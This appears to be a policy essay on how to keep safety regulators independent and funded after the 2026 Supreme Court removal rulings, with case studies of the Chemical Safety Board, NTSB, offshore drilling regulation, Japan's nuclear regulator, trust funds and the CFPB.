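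In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members. The statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and he alleged none of these. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

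The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it on the president's behalf. It counted three of the commission's powers as executive: making rules with the force of law, deciding cases against companies in its own hearings, and suing in federal court. It is hard to design a safety regulator with none of these powers, because such a body could only ask companies to comply.

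The Supreme Court declined to define the limits of executive power, so judges will have to decide on other agencies case by case. Justice Sotomayor's dissent listed some that will probably lose their independence, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters. In December 2025, before the ruling, an appeals court let the president dismiss members of two other boards (DLA Piper, *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence*, 2026).

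The decision makes erosion easier, even though the agencies still exist and keep all their powers. In earlier cases of this kind, the Supreme Court struck down the limit on dismissal and left the rest of the statute in force. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, asked whether Congress would have given these agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. In McCubbins, Noll and Weingast's theory, Congress handed over power in return for a credible promise of non-interference. That promise is now void, but the president keeps the power. Congress would need a new law to take it back, and the president could veto that law.

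### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the Supreme Court reached the opposite result for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). The Fed's governors serve staggered fourteen-year terms, and the president may dismiss them only "for cause". In August 2025, President Trump tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denied. The justices voted five to four to leave in place a lower court's order keeping her in office.

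The majority held that the protection is constitutional and restricts the president. Before making a final decision, a president must tell a governor the evidence and set a deadline for a reply. Whether misconduct counts as cause depends partly on how serious it is and how closely it relates to the job. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the allegations against Cook would be enough, so the president could try again with a proper procedure.

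The Federal Reserve exception will not help most drafters. The Supreme Court based it on a tradition going back to the First Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and which was run by directors chosen by private shareholders. A drafter can copy the Federal Reserve's long terms and separate budget, but a new agency will not have that history. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only monetary policy should get this protection. As a matter of design they have a point, since fear of political meddling is also the usual reason for insulating a nuclear regulator.

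### Can an investigation board still be independent?

In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court majority left some room for independent bodies that only gather facts. It accepted that an agency which "exercises no part of the executive power" need not be under the president's control. It also repeated an older distinction between the power to sue and powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can count as help to Congress. These descriptions seem to fit a board that investigates accidents and publishes recommendations.

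The National Transportation Safety Board, the best-known board of this kind, investigates air crashes and other transport accidents but cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations. In May 2025, the White House dismissed one of its members, Alvin Brown, in a brief email that gave no reason. Democracy Forward's *Brown v Trump amended complaint* (2025) argued on his behalf that the board's work is mostly quasi-legislative and quasi-judicial, and that it has no substantial executive power. A federal district judge disagreed on 31 October 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Brown v. Trump*, the judge held that under *Slaughter* the board's members wield executive power and the president can dismiss them.

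One district court's decision does not bind other courts. The board also hears appeals from pilots who have lost their licences, in addition to investigating accidents. A board that decided no cases and reported only to Congress would have a better argument that its members should be protected from dismissal. Still, a drafter should assume for now that a president can dismiss the members of an ordinary accident board.

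It may be safer to put the investigators in the legislative branch, alongside the Congressional Budget Office. The Supreme Court said that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist with its own functions. Putting the agency there would protect it from presidents but not from Congress, which closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The legislative branch would also be an odd place for investigators who need to reach a crash site within hours and compel companies to hand over records, and a court might decide that such work is executive.

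### Which protections still work

The table combines Lewis's estimates with the legal position after *Slaughter* for an American agency that enforces rules. The middle column shows the factor by which each feature multiplies an agency's median life, calculated as e to the power of the feature's coefficient.

| Feature | Multiplies median life by | Position since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Creation by statute | 1.6 | Unchanged |
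| Exemption from budget-office review | 4.1 | Not at issue in the case, but the president can dismiss leaders who use it |
| Party balance | 3.2 | The president can dismiss the other party's members |
| Fixed terms | 1.5 | The president can end a term early |
| Commission instead of one head | 0.5 | Unchanged |

Party-balance rules and fixed terms now give such agencies little protection. A law can still limit one party to three of five seats, but it cannot stop the president from removing the other two commissioners. The Federal Trade Commission had no Democrats left after the president removed both in March 2025.

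The budget exemption has probably lost some force as well. A commissioner can still send Congress a request that the president dislikes, but the president may then remove the commissioner. The White House had already sought more control over independent agencies before the ruling. Michigan Public (2025) reported that, under an executive order, these agencies had to discuss their plans with White House officials on a regular basis and coordinate their policies with them.

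This could reverse the usual advice about commissions. In the worked example, a commission with working fixed terms and party balance had by far the longest expected life. If those protections no longer work, the commission's median life falls to 20 years, compared with 40 for a regulator with a single head. The comparison is rough, because commissions without these protections were a distinct group in Lewis's data and may have had poor prospects for other reasons. Even so, a drafter who chooses a commission today should have a reason other than durability.

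A commission can have voting rules. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, sets out several options in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Congress could require a quorum, a minimum number of members who must be present before the agency can act. It could also require more than a simple majority for decisions, so that a commission balanced between the parties needs at least one vote from the minority. Other options are to set procedures for how agencies make rules, which the Supreme Court has never questioned, or to require the Senate to confirm more officials.

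Quorum and supermajority requirements make it harder for an agency to act. They help protect safety rules from a commission that wants to repeal them, but they do harm when the agency has to act to keep people safe. After President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board had too few members to decide cases. A president who wants an agency to do nothing can dismiss members and leave their seats empty.

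A drafter can reduce the problem by applying the voting rule only to decisions that weaken protection. For example, a five-seat commission might need four votes to grant an exemption or withdraw a rule, while the chief inspector could order a dangerous plant to close without a vote. The law should require four votes however many seats are filled. Otherwise a president could dismiss the two opponents and let the remaining three decide. This design is untested, and a president could still fill the empty seats with allies if the Senate confirmed them.

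It would also depend on the chief inspector being willing to act. It is unclear whether Congress can still protect officials at that level from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service points out that earlier decisions let Congress restrict the dismissal of some officials appointed by an agency head, and that the Court did not explicitly say in *Slaughter* whether this still holds. Protection for a chief inspector is probably worth including, but the rest of the law should work without it.

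Detailed statutory duties have become more valuable by comparison. A new commissioner can quietly drop a policy of inspecting each plant every year. If a statute requires the inspections, the commissioner can't openly drop them without breaking the law or persuading Congress to change it.

### Agencies under a parliamentary government

A statute adds less protection in a parliamentary system, where a new government can usually change the law quickly. Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell, whose work Lewis discusses, argue that formal structures do not protect policy particularly well where two parties alternate in power. Governments there use other methods, such as delivering a policy's benefits early, spreading them widely and helping its beneficiaries organise.

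British experience mostly supports this. In *The Politics of Agency Death* (2016), Oliver James and colleagues followed the United Kingdom's executive agencies from 1989 to 2012. An executive agency does part of a ministry's work under its own chief executive, and a minister can close one without an act of Parliament. Ministers tended to close agencies that their predecessors had created, regardless of how well the agencies had performed. Agencies with more control over their own finances had some protection.

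The finding on performance suggests that an agency cannot count on good work to survive. It also fits poorly with the idea that governments close agencies after learning about their failures, although routine performance targets may be a poor measure of the rare scandals that Carpenter and Lewis had in mind. The result on finances agrees with the American evidence on budgets, though that evidence may be weak, and both are reasons to look closely at where an agency's money comes from.

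British bodies with their own statutes are harder to abolish than executive agencies, but a determined government can abolish many of them at once. The Public Bodies Act 2011, which Parliament passed the year after a change of government, let ministers abolish a list of statutory bodies by order, subject to Parliament's approval, without a separate act for each.

In systems with few veto points, cross-party agreement may protect an agency better than any clause in its statute. Lewis cites Rui de Figueiredo's argument that when power also changes hands often in such systems, parties are more likely to cooperate than to insulate agencies from their opponents, since each expects to be out of office before long. A drafter working for a British minister could therefore show the bill to the opposition before it is final and accept some of the opposition's amendments. The next minister would then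 have less reason to treat the agency as a predecessor's project.

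## Keeping an agency effective after the disaster is forgotten

The survival studies did not measure enforcement, so the way to see an agency's work weaken is to track its budget, staff and output over time. Four agencies' histories are useful here: two American boards that investigate accidents, the American regulator of offshore drilling, and Japan's nuclear regulator.

### The Chemical Safety Board

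Congress created the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board in 1990, a year after an explosion at a Texas plastics plant killed 23 workers. The board investigates chemical accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot make rules or fine anyone. It has strong formal protections, including its own statute and fixed five-year terms for its five members. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Labor must answer its recommendations in writing within 180 days. The Department of Labor includes the workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

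The Clean Air Act established the board but guaranteed it no money. For seven years the board barely existed outside the statute, until Congress funded its operations in the 1998 fiscal year.

President Trump asked Congress to end the Chemical Safety Board's funding in every budget request of his first term and again for 2026. Congress refused all five requests, by the count in Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. The 2026 request went furthest, since it assumed that the board would start closing before Congress voted, according to AIHA's *Budget Proposal Would Eliminate CSB, Begin Closure This Fiscal Year* (2025). A sixth request followed for 2027.

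The White House argues that the board duplicates the work of EPA and OSHA. Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA, replied in Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* that those two agencies mainly establish whether a company broke an existing rule, while the board also looks for causes that no rule covers, such as tired workers or postponed maintenance. That difference seems real, and closing a board with fewer than 50 employees would probably save little. The board had also publicly criticised the administration's plan to loosen EPA's accident-prevention rules, which probably hurt its case.

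The board's worst years, however, came while Congress was funding it. The board completed one investigation in 2020 and three in 2021, according to Insurance Journal (2022). EPA's inspector general, who also audits the board, blamed leadership disputes, poor internal reviews and vacancies in essential jobs, and found that the board could not fully use the money it had. For well over a year, the board's chair was its only member. Repeated proposals to close an agency probably make it harder to recruit staff, so the failed proposals to close the board may still have done some damage.

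### Longview and the 2027 budget

On 26 May 2026, a tank at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, failed and released about 900,000 gallons of a caustic liquid used to break down wood. Eleven people died. ABC News' *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026) describes the interim findings the board published three months later. Ten months before the failure, a contractor had found that the tank's walls were thinner than the safe minimum and rated the tank "not fit for continued service". The company, Nippon Dynawave, did not make the recommended repairs or take the tank out of use, and two more inspections found the same problem. The board has not yet determined the cause of the failure.

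A stronger board might not have prevented this, since the board doesn't inspect plants. But its quick, specific update suggests it was working far better than in 2020.

Congress was already deciding the board's 2027 budget. Trump had requested no money for it, and a House draft offered $8 million, $6 million less than in 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Eight days after the tank failed, the House Appropriations Committee restored the full $14 million through an amendment from Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, who represents Longview, as her office announced in *Gluesenkamp Perez Secures Full Funding for Federal Agency Investigating Mill Incident* (2026). The full-year budget was still unfinished on 12 November, when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its own draft.

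The Longview disaster probably did not save the board by itself. For 2026, the House had proposed $8.2 million and the Senate $14.4 million, and months before the tank failed, Congress settled on $14 million. Longview may have won the House's support sooner, but the Senate's support seems to matter more. The board's long-standing supporters there include Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican from West Virginia, where the board has opened eight investigations since 2008. Earlier accidents may explain the board's support in both parties.

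Lapses in annual funding still interrupt the Chemical Safety Board's work. Under its *CSB Lapse Plan*, open investigations stop during a lapse, and the 2026 fiscal year began with a 43-day government shutdown.

Vacancies now threaten the board more than its budget does. According to AIHA's *Lack of Full Board Presents Operational Challenges for CSB* (2026), the board has had only two of its five members since July 2025, and both terms end in February 2027. If the Senate has confirmed nobody by then, the board may have no members left to approve the final report on Longview. A president who cannot persuade Congress to close the board could have much the same effect by not nominating new members.

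Even a full board would depend on other agencies to act on its recommendations. In 2024 the board recommended that EPA and OSHA require remote isolation equipment, which lets workers shut off a leak from a safe distance. It had linked the lack of such equipment to three disasters in 2019. The recommendations were still open more than two years after the board made them, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026).

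### The National Transportation Safety Board

Congress modelled the Chemical Safety Board on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB began in 1967 with ties to the Department of Transportation, and Congress made it fully independent in 1974. The main reason for separating investigation from regulation is that the regulator may be partly to blame for an accident. If a plane crashes because the Federal Aviation Administration approved a bad part, investigators who work for that agency would have to fault their own employer.

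In return for this independence, the NTSB has no power to impose its conclusions. The Secretary of Transportation must respond to its recommendations within 90 days but can refuse them. Even so, the NTSB has long reported that recipients adopt more than 80 per cent of its recommendations. That is impressive for a body that can only persuade, and its technical reputation and the publicity around crashes presumably help a lot.

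The adoption rate overstates the NTSB's effectiveness, though, because it gives a new checklist the same weight as a national braking system and ignores delay. After two trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the NTSB recommended automatic systems that stop a train before it hits another. Congress did not require them until 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people. It later postponed the deadline, and the railways finished the work at the end of 2020. The recommendation still counts as a success in the adoption rate, although it took about fifty years to carry out.

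The NTSB faces the same limit with the Army. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The Army stopped its practice flights in the area for nearly two years. In November 2026, the Army was preparing to resume them while the head of the NTSB was still pressing for safety fixes first (Carter, 2026, *NTSB chief presses for safety fixes before Army resumes flights near DCA*).

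The NTSB has had less trouble with its budget than the Chemical Safety Board. In the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the chair thanks President Trump for "steadfast support". The summary of the Chemical Safety Board's *Budget Request FY 2027* reports the president's proposal to eliminate the board's funding. We can only guess why two similar boards are treated so differently, but one reason may be that members of Congress fly often and rarely visit chemical plants.

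The NTSB's membership is less secure. The White House had already dismissed Alvin Brown when the vice chairman announced his retirement in August 2026. His departure would leave three of the board's five seats filled unless another member joined before 2 October, according to Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*. The NTSB's statute sets the quorum at three, so one more dismissal would then stop the board from adopting reports, even if Congress had not cut its budget. It is too early to tell whether the threat of dismissal has affected the NTSB's findings, and a quietly softened report would be hard to recognise.

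The Chemical Safety Board has a more flexible quorum. It normally needs three members, but if fewer are in office, those who remain are enough. This let it keep operating with a single member. A strict quorum might be reasonable for a commission that can withdraw safety rules, but a flexible one looks better for a board that only publishes findings, because a report approved by two people is more useful than no report.

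### Offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon

Before 2010, a single office of the US Interior Department, the Minerals Management Service, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and inspected their rigs. Its staff therefore had to regulate an industry they were also supposed to help grow. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history.

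A month later, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the service split into three. The Office of Natural Resources Revenue now collects the money, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management handles leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement inspects rigs and writes safety rules. All three were running by October 2011. Congress never established the new structure by statute, so it lacks the protection that seems to help agencies most reliably.

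The safety bureau finished its main response to the accident, the well-control rule, in April 2016. The rule set standards for blowout preventers, the stacks of valves that seal a well in an emergency. It also covered well monitoring and independent checks on equipment. The government changed nine months later, and in 2019 the Trump administration loosened several requirements, including those on monitoring and who could certify equipment. In 2023 the Biden administration restored some of what its predecessor had removed and tightened the standard for sealing a well.

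The bureau defended the 2019 revision by saying it left 274 of the 342 provisions, or 80 per cent, unchanged. Like the NTSB's adoption rate, this figure gives every item equal weight, though one weakened blowout preventer requirement could matter more than fifty unchanged paperwork requirements. Still, most of the rule outlasted a government that wanted to loosen it. Changing a regulation in the United States normally requires publishing a proposal, taking comments and giving reasons that a court can review, which slows down any government.

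The six-year wait for the rule was more avoidable. If the bureau had finished it in 2012, companies would have had four years to buy equipment and train crews before the 2016 election, and some would have had less reason to ask for changes.

In 2026, in its budget request for 2027, the Trump administration proposed reversing the split by merging the leasing and safety bureaus into a Marine Minerals Administration. The Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026) gives the budget figures, including income from fees and similar charges.

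| Total budget, millions of dollars | 2026 | President's request for 2027 | House committee bill for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Ocean Energy Management | 191.1 | – | 182.9 |
| Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement | 211.9 | – | 209.4 |
| Marine Minerals Administration | – | 296.2 | – |
| Together | 403.0 | 296.2 | 392.3 |

The merged agency would have about 27 per cent less money than the two bureaus had in 2026. The House committee kept the bureaus separate and cut the safety bureau's budget by only about 1 per cent.

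Royalty collection would remain separate, so the merger would undo only part of the 2010 reform. One agency might save some money on administration and give companies a single office to deal with. But the person responsible for leasing more seabed would again be in charge of the inspectors. That would be less dangerous if the head of safety could stop drilling without that person's consent.

Because Salazar made the split by order, a later secretary may be able to undo much of it by order too. Annual budgets put the Chemical Safety Board at risk every year, but here they give Congress a regular chance to protect the split, which it never wrote into law, by attaching conditions to the money.

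### Japan's 40-year limit

Japan's nuclear safety agency also belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. After the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the Diet, Japan's parliament, abolished that agency and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened in September 2012. Its five commissioners serve five-year terms, and both houses of the Diet must approve them. The law also restricts its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, so that inspectors' careers do not depend on pleasing those ministries.

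The 2012 legislation limited reactors to 40 years of operation and allowed the authority to approve one extension of up to 20 years. Politicians presented extensions as exceptional, but by May 2024 the authority had approved them for eight reactors.

In May 2023, with energy prices high after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Diet loosened the limit. The maximum is still 60 years, but it no longer includes time that a reactor spent shut down for reasons such as safety reviews or court orders. A reactor that had been idle for twelve years on those grounds could run until 72 years after it opened. The ministry now decides on extensions instead of the authority. The authority must instead review each reactor's ageing after 30 years and at least every ten years after that.

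There is a good case that this revision was legitimate. The Diet passed it openly, and reactors don't become physically unsafe at exactly 40 years. American regulators license reactors for 40 years and have approved some for up to 80. Regular reviews could also catch problems that a fixed age limit would miss. The authority itself had said in 2020 that how long Japan should use its reactors was a policy question outside its remit.

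How the change was made is less reassuring. The authority's commissioners endorsed it by four votes to one in February 2023. The geologist Akira Ishiwatari voted against it, objecting that it was not based on new scientific knowledge and did not improve safety. One commissioner who voted in favour complained that they had been working to a deadline set by others. The authority's officials had also met privately with the ministry about the change before the commissioners discussed it in public.

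Replacing a rigid age limit with repeated inspections seems a reasonable revision, as long as the authority can still close a reactor that fails an inspection. Letting the ministry decide on extensions looks more like erosion, even though a new law made the change. The Diet had taken responsibility for safety away from that ministry because of the accident, and no evidence had emerged since that the ministry would be a better judge of old reactors.

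Changes in other cases can be judged by whether they follow new evidence about the hazard, whether the people responsible for safety had a free choice about them, and whether the new protection is at least as strong as the old. Japan's change clearly fails the first test and perhaps the second, while the third depends on how strict the reviews turn out to be. The authority still does not approve restarts automatically. In November 2024 it refused one for the first time, at Tsuruga, because of a possible active fault under the reactor.

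### Warning signs of erosion

Anyone with an agency's annual reports and budgets can check for most of the signs below. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so a single bad figure proves little.

| Sign | What to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | How long seats and senior posts have been empty, and when the remaining terms end | A slow confirmation process |
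| Lost quorum | How many departures would stop the agency from deciding anything | A brief gap between appointments |
| Falling real-terms budget | The budget after inflation, compared with five and ten years ago | Fewer sites to supervise |
| Fewer inspections per site | Inspections divided by active sites | Longer inspections of the riskiest sites |
| Overdue rules | How many legal deadlines the agency has missed, and by how long | A lawsuit that delayed the rule |
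| Slow response to recommendations | The share of five-year-old recommendations that are still open | Changes that take years to build |

Vacancies deserve the most frequent checks because they often appear before an agency's output falls. An investigation can take years, so a board that loses its members today may keep publishing reports for a while. Fixed terms also end on dates known years in advance, so the Chemical Safety Board's February 2027 problem was predictable in 2022.

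An agency's budget can shrink in real terms without anyone voting for a cut. The House committee gave the Chemical Safety Board $14 million for 2027, the same as in 2026. If costs rise by 3 per cent a year, a budget that stays level for ten years loses about 26 per cent of its purchasing power.

A steady number of inspections can hide weaker supervision if the industry is growing. An agency that carries out 200 inspections a year across 400 sites visits each one every two years on average. If the industry grows to 600 sites and the number of inspections stays the same, the average gap becomes three years. Conversely, the number of oil platforms in the Gulf of Mexico has fallen a long way since 2010, so a drop in total inspections there need not mean weaker supervision.

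The average time to close a recommendation can be the most misleading figure, because it usually leaves out recommendations that are still open. If a board makes ten recommendations, and companies adopt eight within a year while regulators ignore the other two for a decade, the average is still under a year. That looks excellent, even though the two open recommendations may be the most important.

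A drafter can require the agency to publish these figures every year and have an outside auditor check them. This helps the agency's defenders make their case, but it doesn't force anyone to act. EPA's inspector general listed the Chemical Safety Board's unfilled seats among its top challenges for both 2025 and 2026, and the board went from three members to two.

Preventing some vacancies is easier than reporting them. The NTSB's statute, for example, lets members stay on after their terms end until a successor takes over. That clause is easy to copy, but it doesn't prevent a vacancy when the president dismisses a member.

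## Paying for enforcement: trust funds, industry fees and annual budgets

Even an agency with every seat filled has to pay its inspectors, and a drafter can choose among four main sources of funding.

- A yearly appropriation is a sum that the legislature votes for each year. The Chemical Safety Board depends on one.
- An earmarked tax goes into a trust fund instead of general revenue.
- Industry fees are charges that regulated companies pay to their regulator.
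- A guaranteed transfer comes from another public body under a standing formula.

| Source of money | If the legislature does nothing | Who can cut it | When costs rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | The money stops | The legislature, every year | The agency has to ask for more |
| Earmarked tax | The tax continues, or ends on its expiry date | The legislature, by ending the tax or voting to spend less of it | A fixed rate loses value |
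| Industry fees | The fees continue | The agency's head, or the legislature by a new law | The agency can usually raise them |
| Guaranteed transfer | The transfer continues, though someone may have to request it | The legislature by a new law, or whoever makes the request | The limit rises only if the law indexes it |

### Yearly votes and industry fees

A yearly vote on an agency's budget gives legislators the most control, because they can change the total and attach text that orders or forbids particular activities. It also gives opponents the most opportunities to weaken enforcement. They don't always need a majority, because funding lapses if the House, the Senate and the president fail to agree.

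Fees avoid that problem if the agency can set and spend them itself. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2025) compares eight American financial regulators. Only two depend mainly on yearly votes by Congress. One of them, the Securities and Exchange Commission, charges the industry fees, but Congress still decides its budget and the agency sets the fees to match. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, charges whatever fees its head considers necessary.

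When a regulator depends on fees, its officials may fear losing the companies that pay them. The Office of Thrift Supervision had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, because savings banks could switch to another supervisor. More than a tenth of its income came from one bank, Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008. Drafters can reduce the risk by giving companies no choice of regulator. Charging by size or hazard instead of per approval also helps, because the agency then earns nothing extra by approving applications.

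### What a trust fund promises

Eric Patashnik argues in *Putting Trust in the US Budget* (2000), the main study of American trust funds, that politicians create them mostly to reduce political uncertainty and to bind governments in the distant future. On this view a trust fund is a political promise, and its strength depends on who paid in and who expects to be paid. People who have paid an earmarked tax can say they are owed something, which gives them a stronger case than people asking for a share of general spending.

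Social Security is strong on both counts, since the workers who pay the tax expect to collect a pension later. A fund for cleaning up accidents is much weaker, because the companies that pay in would be happy to stop, and most of the people who will need the money don't know it before an accident happens. A safety levy therefore can't rely on the loyalty that protects pensions, and its survival depends more on the details of the law.

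Public support may not be enough to create a fund. In 1980 the Carter administration asked Congress to tax the oil industry's windfall profits and put the money into an Energy Security Trust Fund. A Harris poll found 85 per cent of respondents in favour and 10 per cent opposed. Congress accepted the tax but refused the fund, as *Putting Trust in the US Budget* recounts, so later legislators could spend the money on anything. A drafter should put the levy and its purpose in the same clause, so that legislators can't easily accept one without the other.

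Patashnik concluded that such devices work best when they "harness, rather than to override, the natural incentives of officeholders". A fund that pays for visible work in many districts would fit that advice better than one that saves money for an emergency nobody expects soon.

### Why the balance is not a pile of cash

The Congressional Research Service describes a federal trust fund as an accounting mechanism for recording income earmarked for a purpose. Suppose chemical companies pay $100 million into a safety fund. The Treasury spends the cash on the government's current expenses and credits the fund with $100 million in Treasury securities, which are promises by the government to pay itself back. If the money is needed after an explosion ten years later, the Treasury redeems the securities using that year's taxes or new borrowing.

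*Putting Trust in the US Budget* argues that trust funds have still made politicians honour long-term commitments, even though the funds have not set the resources aside. Politicians have sometimes paid more than the earmarked tax brought in. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, looked at 13 dedicated funds and found that 11 also received general revenue. For example, drivers pay into the Highway Trust Fund, and every state expects roads from it. Congress gave that fund $70 billion of general revenue in 2015, according to GAO's *Federal Trust Funds and Other Dedicated Funds*.

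American agencies also need an appropriation to spend the money in a fund, and that appropriation may be permanent or require a new vote each year. If the law creating the fund provides no permanent appropriation, the agency may have to lay off inspectors even while the levy is collected in full and the balance grows. Congress can also appropriate general revenue for a programme whose own tax has ended.

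### Superfund

In 1978 New York declared a health emergency at Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls built around an old chemical dump. Two years later Congress passed the Superfund law, which lets EPA clean up contaminated land and charge the companies responsible. A trust fund pays when EPA can't find those companies or they can't afford the work. The fund's money came from taxes on crude oil and chemicals and, from 1986, a tax on corporate income.

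The taxes expired at the end of 1995, and Congress did not renew them. The fund still had about $3.8 billion in 1996 but had run out by 2003. Congress kept the programme running with general revenue, which shifted the cost from the oil and chemical industries to ordinary taxpayers.

The number of sites where EPA finished clean-up construction fell from about 85 a year in the late 1990s to about 40 between 2002 and 2006 and about 20 around 2010. The lost taxes probably explain only part of this, because the sites left until last tended to be larger and more complicated. Congress had also voted on Superfund's spending every year while the taxes were in force, so it could have cut the programme even when the trust fund was full, or kept it going after the fund was empty. But once the balance ran out, all clean-up spending competed directly with other uses of general revenue, and the programme's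 budget fell in real terms.

The Superfund taxes lapsed without a vote in Congress, and the lapse lasted more than 26 years. Presidents Clinton and Obama both asked Congress to reinstate them. Congress restored the chemical taxes only in the infrastructure law of November 2021, effective July 2022, and the oil tax in a law of August 2022, effective January 2023.

The 2021 law also let EPA spend the new tax income without a further vote. This was an improvement, but Congress then cut the programme's regular appropriation from about $1.28 billion in 2023 to about $540 million in 2024, since the taxes could make up the difference. Guaranteed money may replace money that legislators would otherwise have approved, so a drafter should judge it by its effect on the agency's total budget.

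### The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund

Congress created the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund and an oil tax to support it in 1986, but the tax wasn't collected until January 1990, nine months after the Exxon Valdez spill. The fund pays for the federal response to a spill and compensates some of the victims, and the government then tries to recover the cost from whoever caused the spill. *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) traces the tax's history.

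| Period | Tax per barrel |
|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | 5 cents |
| 1995–2005 | None |
| 2006–2018 | 5 cents, then 8 cents after a 2008 law, then 9 cents from 2017 |
| 2019 | None |
| 2020–2025 | 9 cents |
| From January 2026 | None |

The tax was in force for roughly 24 of the 36 years from 1990 to 2025. It expired again on 31 December 2025, according to the IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026). In June 2026, The Tax Adviser still described it as expired.

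Argus Media's *US Congress allows oil spill tax to expire* put the companies' savings during an earlier lapse at more than $1.5 million a day. At 9 cents a barrel, that implies about 16.7 million taxed barrels a day. If volumes in 2026 are similar, the fund loses about $550 million over the year ($1.5 million × 365).

The fund can afford that for a long time. Its balance rose from $485 million in 2006 to $9.6 billion in 2024 through the tax, interest and Deepwater Horizon penalties. It earned $362 million in interest in 2024, more than it had been spending each year. The law also limits payments for any one spill to $1.5 billion. A legislator could therefore reasonably say that the tax had served its purpose.

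But nobody can predict when the fund will need refilling. BP and other companies paid about $67 billion for Deepwater Horizon themselves. A smaller company might go bankrupt before paying, and two or three such spills would use up a large part of the fund's balance. Congress would then have to reinstate the tax on the oil industry, which took one year after it expired in 2018 but eleven years after it expired in 1994.

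The Superfund oil tax is a useful comparison because the same companies pay it on the same barrels under the same section of the tax code, but it has no expiry date. The oil spill tax ended without anyone voting against it, while the Superfund tax continues at 18 cents a barrel in 2026, even though Republicans in both houses want to repeal it. Senator John Barrasso and Representative Mike Carey introduced a repeal bill in February 2026 (Borst, 2026, *Republicans revive quest to repeal Superfund oil tax*). One pair of taxes can't prove much, especially when one of the funds was so full, but this is about as close to a controlled test of expiry dates as tax law is likely to offer. The result agrees with the hypothesis that neglect helps preserve measures that continue automatically.

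### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in the Dodd-Frank Act to police mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance, and tried to protect its funding from annual budget politics. Each quarter the director requests what is "reasonably necessary", and the Federal Reserve must pay it, up to a yearly cap. From 2013 the law set the cap at 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses of $4.98 billion, or $598 million, to be raised each year with an index of employment costs. The law also bars the congressional appropriations committees from reviewing the transfers.

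This arrangement worked well for fourteen years. The House passed bills several times to put the CFPB on yearly appropriations, but none became law. The formula stayed in place even in 2017 and 2018, when Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency. The bureau's yearly funding requests rose from $161 million in 2011 to $729 million in 2024. In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected, by seven votes to two, a claim by lenders that the arrangement was unconstitutional, holding that a standing formula set by Congress counts as a valid appropriation.

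The ruling settled whether Congress could fund an agency in this way, but Congress could still change the funding. In July 2025 a new Republican majority cut the cap from 12 per cent to 6.5 per cent in a budget law, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. This lowered the 2025 cap from $823 million to $446 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2026 update of *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget*. The cap is still indexed, so it rose to about $467 million for 2026.

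The more immediate threat came from the CFPB's own leadership. President Trump dismissed the director, Rohit Chopra, early in 2025 and put the White House budget director, Russell Vought, in charge. Vought stopped requesting money and ran the CFPB on its reserves. Late that year, the Justice Department defended this on legal grounds. Under the statute, the transfers come from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", and since the Federal Reserve was operating at a loss, the department argued that there was nothing to transfer.

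On 30 December 2025, a federal judge in Washington ordered Vought, the CFPB's acting director, to request funds for the agency. Vought asked for $145 million for the first quarter of 2026 and $75.8 million for the second. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Vought requests $75.8 million for CFPB for 3rd quarter of fiscal year* (2026) compares the second request with $104.2 million for the same three months of 2024 and nothing in 2025. Four quarters at $75.8 million would come to $303 million, about two-thirds of the new cap, so Vought's choices were restricting the CFPB more tightly than Congress's cut.

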